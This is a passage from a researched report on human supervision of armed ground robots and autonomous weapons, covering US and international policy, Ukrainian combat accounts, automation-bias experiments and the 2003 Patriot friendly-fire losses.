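Congress could write parts of the policy into law, which would stop the Pentagon from removing them alone. Several senators introduced bills in early June. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. The Senate Armed Services Committee included large parts of Kelly's bill in its draft of the annual defence bill, along with most of a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

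Arms Control Today gives the fullest account of that draft. It would require weapons to let a person supervise them, intervene, stop an engagement and take manual control. Controllers would need adequate data to monitor the weapon, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and set up a register of failures and near misses.

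If a robot mistakenly killed a farmer, investigators could use those records to find out whether the operator chose him as the target or accepted the software's choice. To judge whether the operator had checked the target, they would also need the video shown on the screen at the time and a record of how long the operator watched it.

The draft wouldn't require a person to confirm each target. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive uses but doesn't define. A supervised robot that picked its own targets might well comply. The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and it assigned the checks on their performance to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed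 to cut by two-thirds.

The title of Bloomberg Law's article refers to a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over uses of Anthropic's model Claude, including in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute helped bring the issue to Congress, but it didn't change what the directive requires of a robot's operator.

The Senate committee approved its bill in June by 18 votes to 9. The House version instead orders the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's was still the committee text. Congress had not enacted a final bill by early December,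 so the Senate committee's provisions could still change or be dropped.

### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets, but the country has no official framework on the subject. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it has the same legal duty to verify targets as Britain. Without a framework, it is unclear whether a drone pilot's report is enough or whether the robot's own operator must see the target. Units may interpret the rule differently, and a new order could change it without any public process.

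Britain's position is closer to the American one than it first sounds. In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The lifecycle includes design, testing and deployment as well as firing, so engineers who limit what a gun can shoot at and a commander who limits where it can operate both count as involved. This wording rules out a weapon that nobody controls at any stage, but it leaves open whether an operator must visually confirm each target before the weapon fires.

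### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They have struggled even to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In 2023 the United Nations set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments have not met it.

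By 2023, more than 70 countries wanted a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for one. The group's proposal, which resembles the Red Cross's, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or work without meaningful human control, and regulate the rest. The United States preferred a voluntary code of conduct, but its 2021 proposal for one won little support.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under a U.N. convention agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that experts have two years to produce a text. The United States had proposed a five-year process to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so either country can block a text it opposes.

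The most important drafting question for armed ground robots is whether the rules will treat people differently from equipment. A binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require armies to have a person choose each human target, even if their software became very accurate. A general requirement for "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" control would let each government decide whether a person must do so. The negotiators have not yet decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

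## How are armed ground robots supervised in combat in Ukraine?

In the Ukrainian engagements with the fullest public accounts, a person fired the robot's gun. The accounts are much vaguer about who identified the target and what that person could see. Most of these accounts come from the units that operate the robots or the companies that sell them, and both gain from publicising success. NC13, the unit behind several of the best-known operations, runs a crowdfunding campaign to develop its robots, according to Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought*.

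| Event | Who saw the target? | On what feed? | Who fired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads held for 45 days, summer 2025 | Drone crews; unclear whether the operator saw each target too | Aerial drones and the robot's thermal camera | The operator |
| Armoured carrier destroyed, December 2025 | The operator | The robot's thermal sight | The operator |
| Russian soldiers surrender to robots, 2025 and 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Not applicable |
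| NC13 fires at a tree line, 2026 | Operators watched the trees; unclear whether they saw anyone | Black-and-white video | The operators |
| Assault by 28 robots, reported November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test of ten autonomous drones, about 2024 | Reportedly nobody | Reportedly none | Reportedly the software |

Combat is still a small part of what ground robots do. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* includes supply and evacuation missions in its total for August 2026. Deccan Herald attributes more than 9,000 missions in an earlier month to robots carrying explosives, guns or rockets, but that figure probably covers all ground-robot missions, since it isn't far above the 7,000 that the defence minister gave for robots of every kind in another month. Nobody seems to have published how often robots fire their guns.

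### Forty-five days at a crossroads

In the summer of 2025, a single Droid TW 12.7 robot replaced an infantry team at a contested crossroads. Its operators belonged to the Third Assault Brigade and later formed NC13, now the ground-robot strike unit of the Third Army Corps. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, reports that they controlled the robot from a secure shelter and that the brigade lost nobody.

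*A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports a corps spokesperson's account to Defense One of how the robot was supervised. The operator was about 10 km away, and drones overhead showed enemy movement in real time. "Once a threat was confirmed", the spokesperson said, the operator got a signal and fired the machine gun.

The spokesperson didn't specify whether the drone crew, an officer watching their video, or the robot's operator had confirmed the threat. Other accounts make it more likely that someone other than the operator chose many of the targets. Mykola Zinkevych, NC13's commander, told Business Insider that a command and observation post in the area requested each deployment. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* says that the robot answered "calls for fire", a term soldiers normally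 use for artillery. The operator may therefore have fired where an observer directed, as an artillery crew does.

Much of the shooting was also *suppressive fire*, which soldiers aim at an area to stop the enemy from moving or shooting back. The gunner doesn't need to see anyone. If a drone crew reported Russian soldiers in some bushes, the operator could have looked at the bushes through the gunsight, seen no one, and fired as asked. The operator would have confirmed only the location and relied on the drone crew to check who was there.

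Accounts of the robot's routine differ. UNITED24 Media says the operator sent it out each morning, and Defence Leaders adds that it withdrew to cover each evening. Zinkevych told Business Insider that it left its post every two days for servicing by a crew 4 km behind the front. Both could be true if the robot spent its nights nearby and went back for servicing every second day. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine fields army of robots as Russia falls back on horses* (2026) says the robot's thermal camera enabled it to fight off night assaults, which is harder to reconcile with it withdrawing each evening.

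The overhead watch may not have been continuous either. Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon*, which retells a report in The Telegraph, says the robot was especially valuable in fog, rain and snow, when aerial drones couldn't see and Russian groups tried to slip through. Snow doesn't fit a summer mission, so some of these details may come from later missions. Business Insider dates the whole mission to December, when the corps released its video, but UNITED24 Media cites reports of it from 15 November.

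The robot was most useful to the brigade in fog, when its operator had the least information. An operator who loses the drones' view has to identify people with the robot's own camera, which is low to the ground.

### An armoured carrier in the fog

In the clearest case of an operator seeing a target and then firing at it, a Droid TW 12.7 robot from the 5th Separate Assault Brigade destroyed an MT-LB, a lightly armoured Soviet-designed carrier, near Kostiantynivka in the Donetsk region. The attack killed some of the soldiers riding on the carrier. DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer, calls this the first documented case of a ground robot destroying an armoured vehicle in combat.

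Army Recognition's *Ukraine's TW-12.7 Combat Droid Outflanks Russian MT-LB Carrier* relies on the brigade's account. The brigade expected a night assault and placed several robots to cover the likely routes. One operator spotted the carrier with a thermal sight and fired short bursts through its side. The carrier lost steering and rolled past within centimetres of the robot. The operator then fired into its rear, where the troops sit.

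Yurii Poritskyi, who runs DevDroid, gave a similar account in NV's *How Ukrainian ground robots fight, deliver weapons, and save lives*. In his version, the operator was more than a kilometre away and opened fire when the carrier appeared on the monitor. Reconnaissance video later showed six or seven bodies.

Poritskyi also said the fog was so thick that even thermal cameras saw only white haze, which seems to contradict the brigade's account of a thermal sight. The most likely explanation is distance, since fog that blocks a drone's view from high above a road may still let a camera beside the road detect a hot engine a few dozen metres away. NV dates the fight to 10 December, while Army Recognition gives that as the date ArmyInform published the video.

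At such short range, the operator would have had little trouble recognising an armoured carrier. But both armies use the MT-LB, so the operator needed more than a clear image to tell whose it was. The operator could rely on the direction it came from, the soldiers riding on it and the brigade's expectation of an attack on that road. Neither account describes what the operator could see of the soldiers before firing into the rear, or whether any of them had a chance to surrender.

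### Does the Droid TW fire by itself?

Ukraine's defence ministry says the Droid TW detects, recognises and tracks targets autonomously. Some reports say it also engages them autonomously. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the AI system "directly engaged enemy forces" during the 45-day mission. The entry is poor evidence of an autonomous shot, because its text is labelled as AI-generated and it conflicts with the corps's statement that the operator fired.

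An older report, StrategyPage's *Ukraine Creates a Killer Robot* (2023), describes an early DevDroid turret whose software was supposed to tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones, and adds that the operator "can cancel a decision to open fire". Read literally, this means the software decided to fire and a person could stop it, which in US terms would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But the same passage says the system lets the operator fire on enemy soldiers, so the wording may just be imprecise.

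dev.ua's *Ukrainian DevDroid created an AI system for UGV that helps capture targets* reports that Oleg Prots, one of DevDroid's founders, said making the company's turrets fully autonomous would be no problem technically but would raise "a lot of legal conflicts", such as who would be responsible if one shot a Ukrainian soldier. He thinks an operator should fire the final shot. The head of DevDroid has said that the turrets have no automatic shooting option because of the risk of friendly fire, but that the company could enable one once it had more experience and more feedback from soldiers.

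These statements agree with the ministry's description and with Army Recognition's, which says that the operator always decides whether to fire. The Droid TW therefore automates the steps before the shot, and a person fires. DevDroid's remark that it could "enable" automatic shooting suggests that nothing physical prevents it, although the company hasn't published the design of the firing circuit. Business Insider considered it unclear how far the robot could fight autonomously. That is fair as a description of what the robot could do, but too cautious given how units say they use it.

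A Ukrainian official told Defense One that a soldier must control and coordinate everything that happens in war, which is consistent with the defence ministry's rule that people verify targets. One reason to keep a person in control, the analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told the same outlet, is that robots still fight in areas where children and elderly people live. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* quotes a former government adviser who said that recognition software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. People noticed the error and nobody died, but it persuaded them not to delegate the decision to software.

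Prots also said the AI should give the operator all the information about the target. The article doesn't specify whether that includes a live picture or is only the software's label.

### Waiting for an alert

Poritskyi says a typical mission is to drive to a position and sit there for two or three days while the turret sweeps its sector with a thermal camera. The operator doesn't have to watch all the time, because software sends an alert when it detects heat or movement. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* describes two settings, one that alerts the operator to any change in the picture and another that alerts the operator only to people.

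Having software watch the road and alert the operator is a sensible way to spare a tired soldier three days of staring at nothing. It also gives the software a large part in supervision, even though a person fires. If the software misses somebody, the operator may not look until that person is very close. If it sends an alert, the operator starts watching partway through and may not know that the man on the screen has just thrown away his rifle. A recording of the previous minute would help if the operator had time to watch it.

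The cameras' range may also be shorter than the ministry's figures suggest. Poritskyi told Militarnyi that the daytime camera can spot targets at up to 1 km and the thermal camera at 600–700 metres, whereas the ministry gives 1.5 km and 1 km. Under the assumptions used earlier, an operator who didn't zoom in could recognise what kind of person a target was at about 250 metres with the daytime camera and 150–175 metres with the thermal camera.

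Some shots in combat have been at longer range. Konyk reports in *Ukrainian ground robot survives artillery strike and helps repel Russian assault* that soldiers of the 32nd Mechanised Brigade used a ground robot to kill two Russians from about 300 metres in February 2026. A modest zoom would have been enough to recognise them at that distance, and the soldiers may also have had a drone overhead. Konyk doesn't specify the camera's zoom or whether a drone was present.

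Konyk's main story, from March 2026, leaves the operator's role unclear. It describes a smaller version of the robot, the Droid TW 7.62, working with a special unit called Disney Squad. According to DevDroid, the robot detected and destroyed two Russian drones lying beside a road, then detected two infantrymen and killed one of them. After surviving an artillery strike, it opened fire on the next group. The account credits the robot with nearly every action, though the article lists only detection, acquisition and tracking among the robot's AI functions. Nothing in the account suggests that the gun fired by itself, but it doesn't describe a person checking the targets either.

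Poritskyi better describes another case, which he attributes to the Security Service of Ukraine. A robot was covering a road when three Russian soldiers appeared. The operator identified them and opened fire, killing one. Machine-gun fire then pinned down another soldier for half an hour until an attack drone arrived. Throughout that time, the operator needed to keep checking whether the man was still fighting, wounded or trying to surrender.

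### At the screens with NC13

The best outside account of operators at work is a Reuters report on a visit to NC13, which The Jerusalem Post published in September 2026 as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. In a command centre in the Kharkiv region, operators holding controllers sat before screens showing black-and-white video from the battlefield. They sprayed a line of trees with a robot's machine gun while team members talked over Discord, a messaging service.

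This supports the units' claim that people control the guns, but that claim reveals little about the target. The operators were watching live video of the trees, but it is unclear whether they could see anyone among them. A black-and-white picture wouldn't show the coloured tape that soldiers in this war often wear to mark their side. The operators may have known from a drone that Russian soldiers were there, in which case the important check took place on another screen.

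The Discord conversation could be useful because a drone pilot who sees a Ukrainian patrol near the trees can warn the gunner at once. But if several people agree that the trees are full of Russian soldiers, a gunner who sees only branches on the screen may find it hard to object.

NC13 reports that in nine months it carried out more than 60 assault and special operations, 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines and over 400 strikes (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). The unit also says it has saved 6,000 lives. Zinkevych told Tucha that this is the number of people the robots replaced, so sending two explosive robots to destroy a dugout counts as replacing up to eight soldiers. Most of those soldiers would presumably have survived, so the figure is not a count of deaths avoided.

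Many of NC13's robots carry explosives instead of a gun and destroy themselves with the target. UNITED24 Media describes one operation in which operators steered a robot for more than 20 km under attack from Russian drones and set off 12 anti-tank mines inside a shelter. Militarnyi's *Ground Drone from 3rd Assault Brigade Destroyed Bunker with Russian Infantry Inside* (2026) draws on reconnaissance drone video of a survivor trying to crawl out of the rubble after a similar attack in August.

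When a robot reaches the door of a bunker, its operator can confirm the building but usually not the people in it, so the decision to attack depends on earlier surveillance of who went in and out. A survivor in the rubble may be too badly hurt to fight. An explosive robot can't attack him again, but a machine-gun robot nearby could, and its operator would have to look carefully before firing.

In September, NC13 combined the two kinds of weapon during Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps's autumn offensive near Lyman. Militarnyi's *UGVs With Grenade Launchers Attack Russian Positions During Operation Vivaldi* (2026) reports that the unit fitted explosive robots with grenade launchers, which the robots fired at Russian positions before blowing up among them. The corps says the offensive had recaptured 176 square kilometres by October, but infantry and aerial drones also fought in it.

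Other units also combine several machines in one attack. razomua.media describes an assault by the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment on two occupied buildings, in which at least two Droid TW 12.7s worked with a bomber drone and an explosive drone. The regiment says it killed five Russian soldiers. After a comparable operation by the Lava Regiment, Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* points out that dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers and signallers supported it. "Fully robotised" described only the battlefield, and people supervised the operation from elsewhere. With so many involved, the person who fires may know the target only from information passed along by several colleagues.

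### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025, shortly after it began using ground robots for attacks, the Third Assault Brigade carried out what it calls a fully robotic assault. Small attack drones hit the Russian fortifications first, and ground robots carrying explosives followed. Zinkevych told Tucha that the operation captured territory and enemy soldiers. NC13's deputy commander later told Reuters that at least two prisoners had surrendered to the unit's ground robots, and a mechanic said that explosive robots like the ones in his workshop had been used to take prisoners.

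These claims are plausible but come only from the soldiers involved. It isn't clear which cameras the operators were watching or how they recognised the surrenders. The operators must have had time to notice the surrenders and hold back the explosives, which suggests that somebody was watching the people and not just the bunker.

Ukraine already had a procedure for surrendering to aerial drones. 404 Media describes official video instructions under which a Russian soldier could send a text message, wait for a drone and follow it with his hands up. The procedure depends mainly on the message, which lets the drone's pilot know whom to expect and where. A soldier who suddenly comes under fire from a hidden machine gun can't arrange his surrender in advance. He has to hope that the operator can see his hands, understands what he means and stops in time.

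The robot can't search a prisoner for weapons, so somebody must keep watching him until he reaches Ukrainian soldiers. Two surrenders is a small number for a unit that runs operations nearly every day. Perhaps few Russian soldiers want to surrender, robots rarely get close enough, or some people who tried to surrender weren't seen. The public accounts don't show which explanation is right.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

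The largest reported assault by armed ground robots is one of the least documented. In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels said that the Third Army Corps had sent 28 robots against Russian positions near Lyman. According to the channels, as relayed in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two robots had automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight were explosive robots.

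The channels said that Russian reconnaissance spotted the group and that drones stopped it by crashing into the robots or dropping bombs on them. They still called the attack an alarm bell, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. Russian military bloggers have an interest in reporting a Ukrainian failure, and perhaps in exaggerating the threat so that their own army buys more robots. První zprávy's *Ukrajinská armáda nasadila poblíž Limanu bojové roboty* (2026) notes that the channels published video of the fighting, but Ukraine had not confirmed the attack as of 7 November.

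Ukrainian and Western writers mostly accepted the report of an all-robot assault. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, judged that the Russian drones had won this time and that their win wouldn't matter much. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) says, without citing a Ukrainian unit, that operators controlled the machines remotely and that no Ukrainian infantry took part. The attack probably took place in some form, since there is video, but the number of robots is less certain.

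None of these reports identifies who chose the targets or fired, which is a serious gap given the number of robots. The 20 robots with launchers may each have had a gunner, or a few operators may have switched between them. An operator who had just switched might have had only seconds to work out where the robot was, what its camera was pointing at and whether Ukrainian soldiers were nearby. Operators wouldn't need to look closely before firing a launcher at a known trench, but they would before firing at people who came out of it.

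The same article by 24 Kanal links the assault to a tactic called Griffon, in which large drones drop ground robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines. The robots then start moving towards their targets autonomously. This describes autonomous driving only, but a robot that has travelled so far by itself may have a weak communication link to the person who is supposed to check the target.

### How the link shapes supervision

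In 2023, StrategyPage reported that DevDroid's operators worked 100 metres from the turret, connected by cable or through a Starlink terminal. Two years later, the operator at the crossroads was 10 km away. The Ukrainian state arms exporter SpetsTechnoExport's page *Droid TW-12.7* gives a deployment radius of up to 5 km from the control station, so the standard radio probably wasn't enough for the crossroads mission unless the unit had relays. The exporter also offers a mesh network (in which radios relay messages for each other), a mobile-phone connection and Starlink.

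Nasha Niva says the operator can be up to 25 km away, but it seems to have confused this distance with how far the robot can drive, which is 25 km.

Poritskyi is too optimistic in saying that communications stopped being a problem once small Starlink terminals appeared in early 2025 and let an operator control a robot from any distance. Other developers complain that rough ground and tree cover disrupt the link. A parked robot should have fewer of these problems than a moving one. Army Recognition concludes that the Droid TW is better suited to static defence and local counter-attacks than to fast offensives because it depends on a stable link. This dependence may help explain why so many of the successful missions are ambushes, in which the crew can choose a spot with good reception and wait.

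Satellite control also depends on the company that provides it. Russian units using Starlink terminals without authorisation lost service in February 2026, when SpaceX and Ukraine restricted it to registered terminals. It is unclear how many armed Russian ground robots this affected, but such a decision can cut the video and controls of many robots at once. An army whose robots all use the same service needs to plan for that.

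Jamming, hills and vegetation disrupt the signals of ground robots more than those of aerial drones, which usually have a clearer signal path. A 24 Kanal article describes this as the main obstacle to larger robot assaults and recommends fibre-optic cable or some AI. A cable keeps the operator's video and controls working while the enemy jams the radio, although it can snag or break. AI lets the robot continue without the operator, and if that includes firing, losing the link also removes the human check.

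Russia tested the Uran-9 in Syria well before the full-scale war in Ukraine. The robot is much heavier than the Droid TW and carries a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. According to Army Recognition, Russian assessments of the early trials found persistent communication problems, limited autonomy and poor awareness of the robot's surroundings. Army Recognition concludes that a poor communication link can make a heavy robot more of a burden than a help.

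Russia has since turned to smaller machines. První zprávy reports that Russian forces used tracked robots with automatic grenade launchers near Avdiivka in March 2024, and later used armed models called Kurier and Impuls. Much less is publicly known about how Russian operators check their targets than about how Ukrainian operators do, so we can't assume that both sides follow the same practice.

### The reported autonomous drone strike

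The most concrete claim is about aerial drones that Ukraine allegedly let kill without a person choosing the target. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test from about two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died.

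The claim is technically credible, since attacking anything in an area doesn't require the difficult task of telling soldiers from civilians. But its only source is one person in an industry that benefits from a reputation for advanced technology, and the headline is more certain than that evidence justifies. Small Wars Journal is more careful, adding "if true" and calling the mission a one-off.

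Even if the account is correct, it is weak support for letting a ground robot fire by itself. An explosive drone can attack only once. Its crew chooses when to launch it and where to send it, and the mission is over within minutes. A machine-gun robot may sit beside a road for three days with enough ammunition for many bursts, and its software would have to decide whether to fire each time something moved.

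The risk of a wrong attack grows with the number of people the software assesses. Suppose it wrongly attacks 1% of them and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong attack in *n* decisions is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten drones that each make one decision and about 87% for a robot that assesses 200 people during its stay. Real errors wouldn't be independent, because software that misclassifies one farmer with a shovel will probably misclassify the next, but the robot would still have many more chances to make a mistake than the drones.

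The situation around the gun also changes while it is in position. Ukrainian soldiers may withdraw along the road it covers, or a resident may come back for a relative. Someone wounded by the first burst may still be moving, and a gun that fires at movement would shoot them again. An explosive drone can seriously harm the wrong person, but it can't keep firing at someone who has fallen.

A parked gun has some advantages over a drone. Its crew can limit the directions it fires in, study the ground for days beforehand and, as long as the link works, switch it off. A drone flying without a link can't be recalled. An automatic gun covering a narrow, deserted strip of ground might therefore be easier to control than ten drones searching a village. The crossroads that the Droid TW guarded in 2025 was less suited to automatic fire, because both armies had reason to use it and the operator needed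 drones overhead to know who was coming.

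## Does human confirmation prevent mistakes?

Human confirmation prevents some mistakes but misses others. It helps only if the person rejects a bad suggestion, and in experiments people often accept wrong advice from software. They also reject some correct advice. In combat, American missile crews have shot down friendly aircraft even with people supervising the weapon.

### Experiments with wrong advice

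In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

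People changed their answers 23% of the time. Those with a middle level of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most, with an estimated 25% chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most.

Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake. Participants also had good reason to want help, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often AI would mislead a competent operator.

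*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets got 77% right in the practice rounds. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

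Those rates look low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably inflated. The number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

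The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the matched public switched about as often with either description. Training may explain the cadets' better judgment, but the comparison can't prove it, because the cadets took the test three years after the public did and all came from one academy.

People are harder to identify than aircraft. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot adviser disagreed with them at random, and they changed their minds often enough to reduce their accuracy by about 20%. They were less willing to change a judgment from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is the safer tendency.

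Expertise reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

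A robot's operator could easily face the same sequence of many correct labels followed by a wrong one. A 2016 research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better recognition software could therefore make fewer mistakes but leave the operator less likely to catch each one.

A person can also make an accurate system worse. In the experiments in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people matched faces more accurately with help from a simulated recognition system that was more than 90.5% accurate than without it, but less accurately than the system alone. They overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors.

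Total accuracy treats all errors alike, so this doesn't settle the matter for armed robots. An operator who wrongly refuses a shot may let an enemy soldier escape or leave friendly troops in danger, while one who wrongly approves a shot may kill a civilian. An army could reasonably accept a less accurate combination of person and machine if most of the extra errors were refusals.

### How good is the recognition software?

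The value of the operator's check also depends on how often the software is wrong. In an early test at Fort Carson, Colorado, in July and August 2020, soldiers controlled four converted M113 carriers from two Bradley fighting vehicles. Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that Brigadier General Coffman said aided target recognition worked while the vehicle was stationary. The Army still had to work out how to use it on the move and how to pass the result to the gunner.

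Coffman gave no error rates, and computer vision has improved a great deal in six years, so his verdict is a poor guide to current software. Unfamiliar conditions are likely to remain a problem for longer. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, warns that software trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another without alerting the operator. A program trained on clean vehicles in summer may later have to identify the same vehicles under netting, mud or snow.

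A commander can learn very little from a single accuracy score. Software could score 95% on test images and still misclassify most of the people in one village, if the test included nobody dressed like them. A useful report would give separate error rates for moving and parked robots, for fog and rain, for camouflaged targets, and for civilians holding tools or weapons. Without these separate rates, nobody can work out how many mistakes an operator would have to catch, or in which conditions.

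### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fought eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who investigated the human side of the losses, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in much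 more crowded airspace, where objects were easier to misidentify.

Patriot operators saw symbols for friend, foe or unknown moving across a map of the sky. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a manager at Raytheon, the system's main manufacturer, explained that each battery had two operators, who looked at identical displays and confirmed targets together. This helps if one operator misreads the display, but not if the computer has put the wrong symbol on an aircraft, because both operators see the same error.

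The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began to descend, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile.

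The British inquiry found several causes:

- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and was too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that could have served as a backup.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture.
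- Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if it had really been a missile. The American investigation put more weight on the IFF failure and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

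After this loss, commanders added a second check. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the launchers to "ready". Hawley says the director meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order caused the first available launcher to fire. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

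The official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs in saying that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and that the centre ordered two launches. Each one's report made the others more confident. Hawley's account is more detailed and better explains how a check meant to prevent a launch caused one.

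Hawley also says that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. US Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Army had plenty of warning. UPI (2003) reported that in a 1988 exercise, Patriot batteries "fired on" straying friendly jets 50% of the time when IFF was jammed, and 6% of the time when it worked. Later tests showed that the software misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that developers hadn't fully fixed the problem and that operator training didn't cover it. He had described the dangers of relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper.

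The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended more operator involvement and control. It said the Patriots' largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but the systems met only nine enemy missiles among about 41,000 friendly flights. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused any damage. However, the automation was poor at detecting when conditions differed from those it was designed for.

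A similar accident happened in December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes it to many causes, some systemic. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the carrier strike group first realised something was seriously wrong when its military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track previously identified as an anti-ship missile.

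### From a radar screen to a gunsight

An armed ground robot differs from a Patriot battery in ways that both help and hurt its operator.

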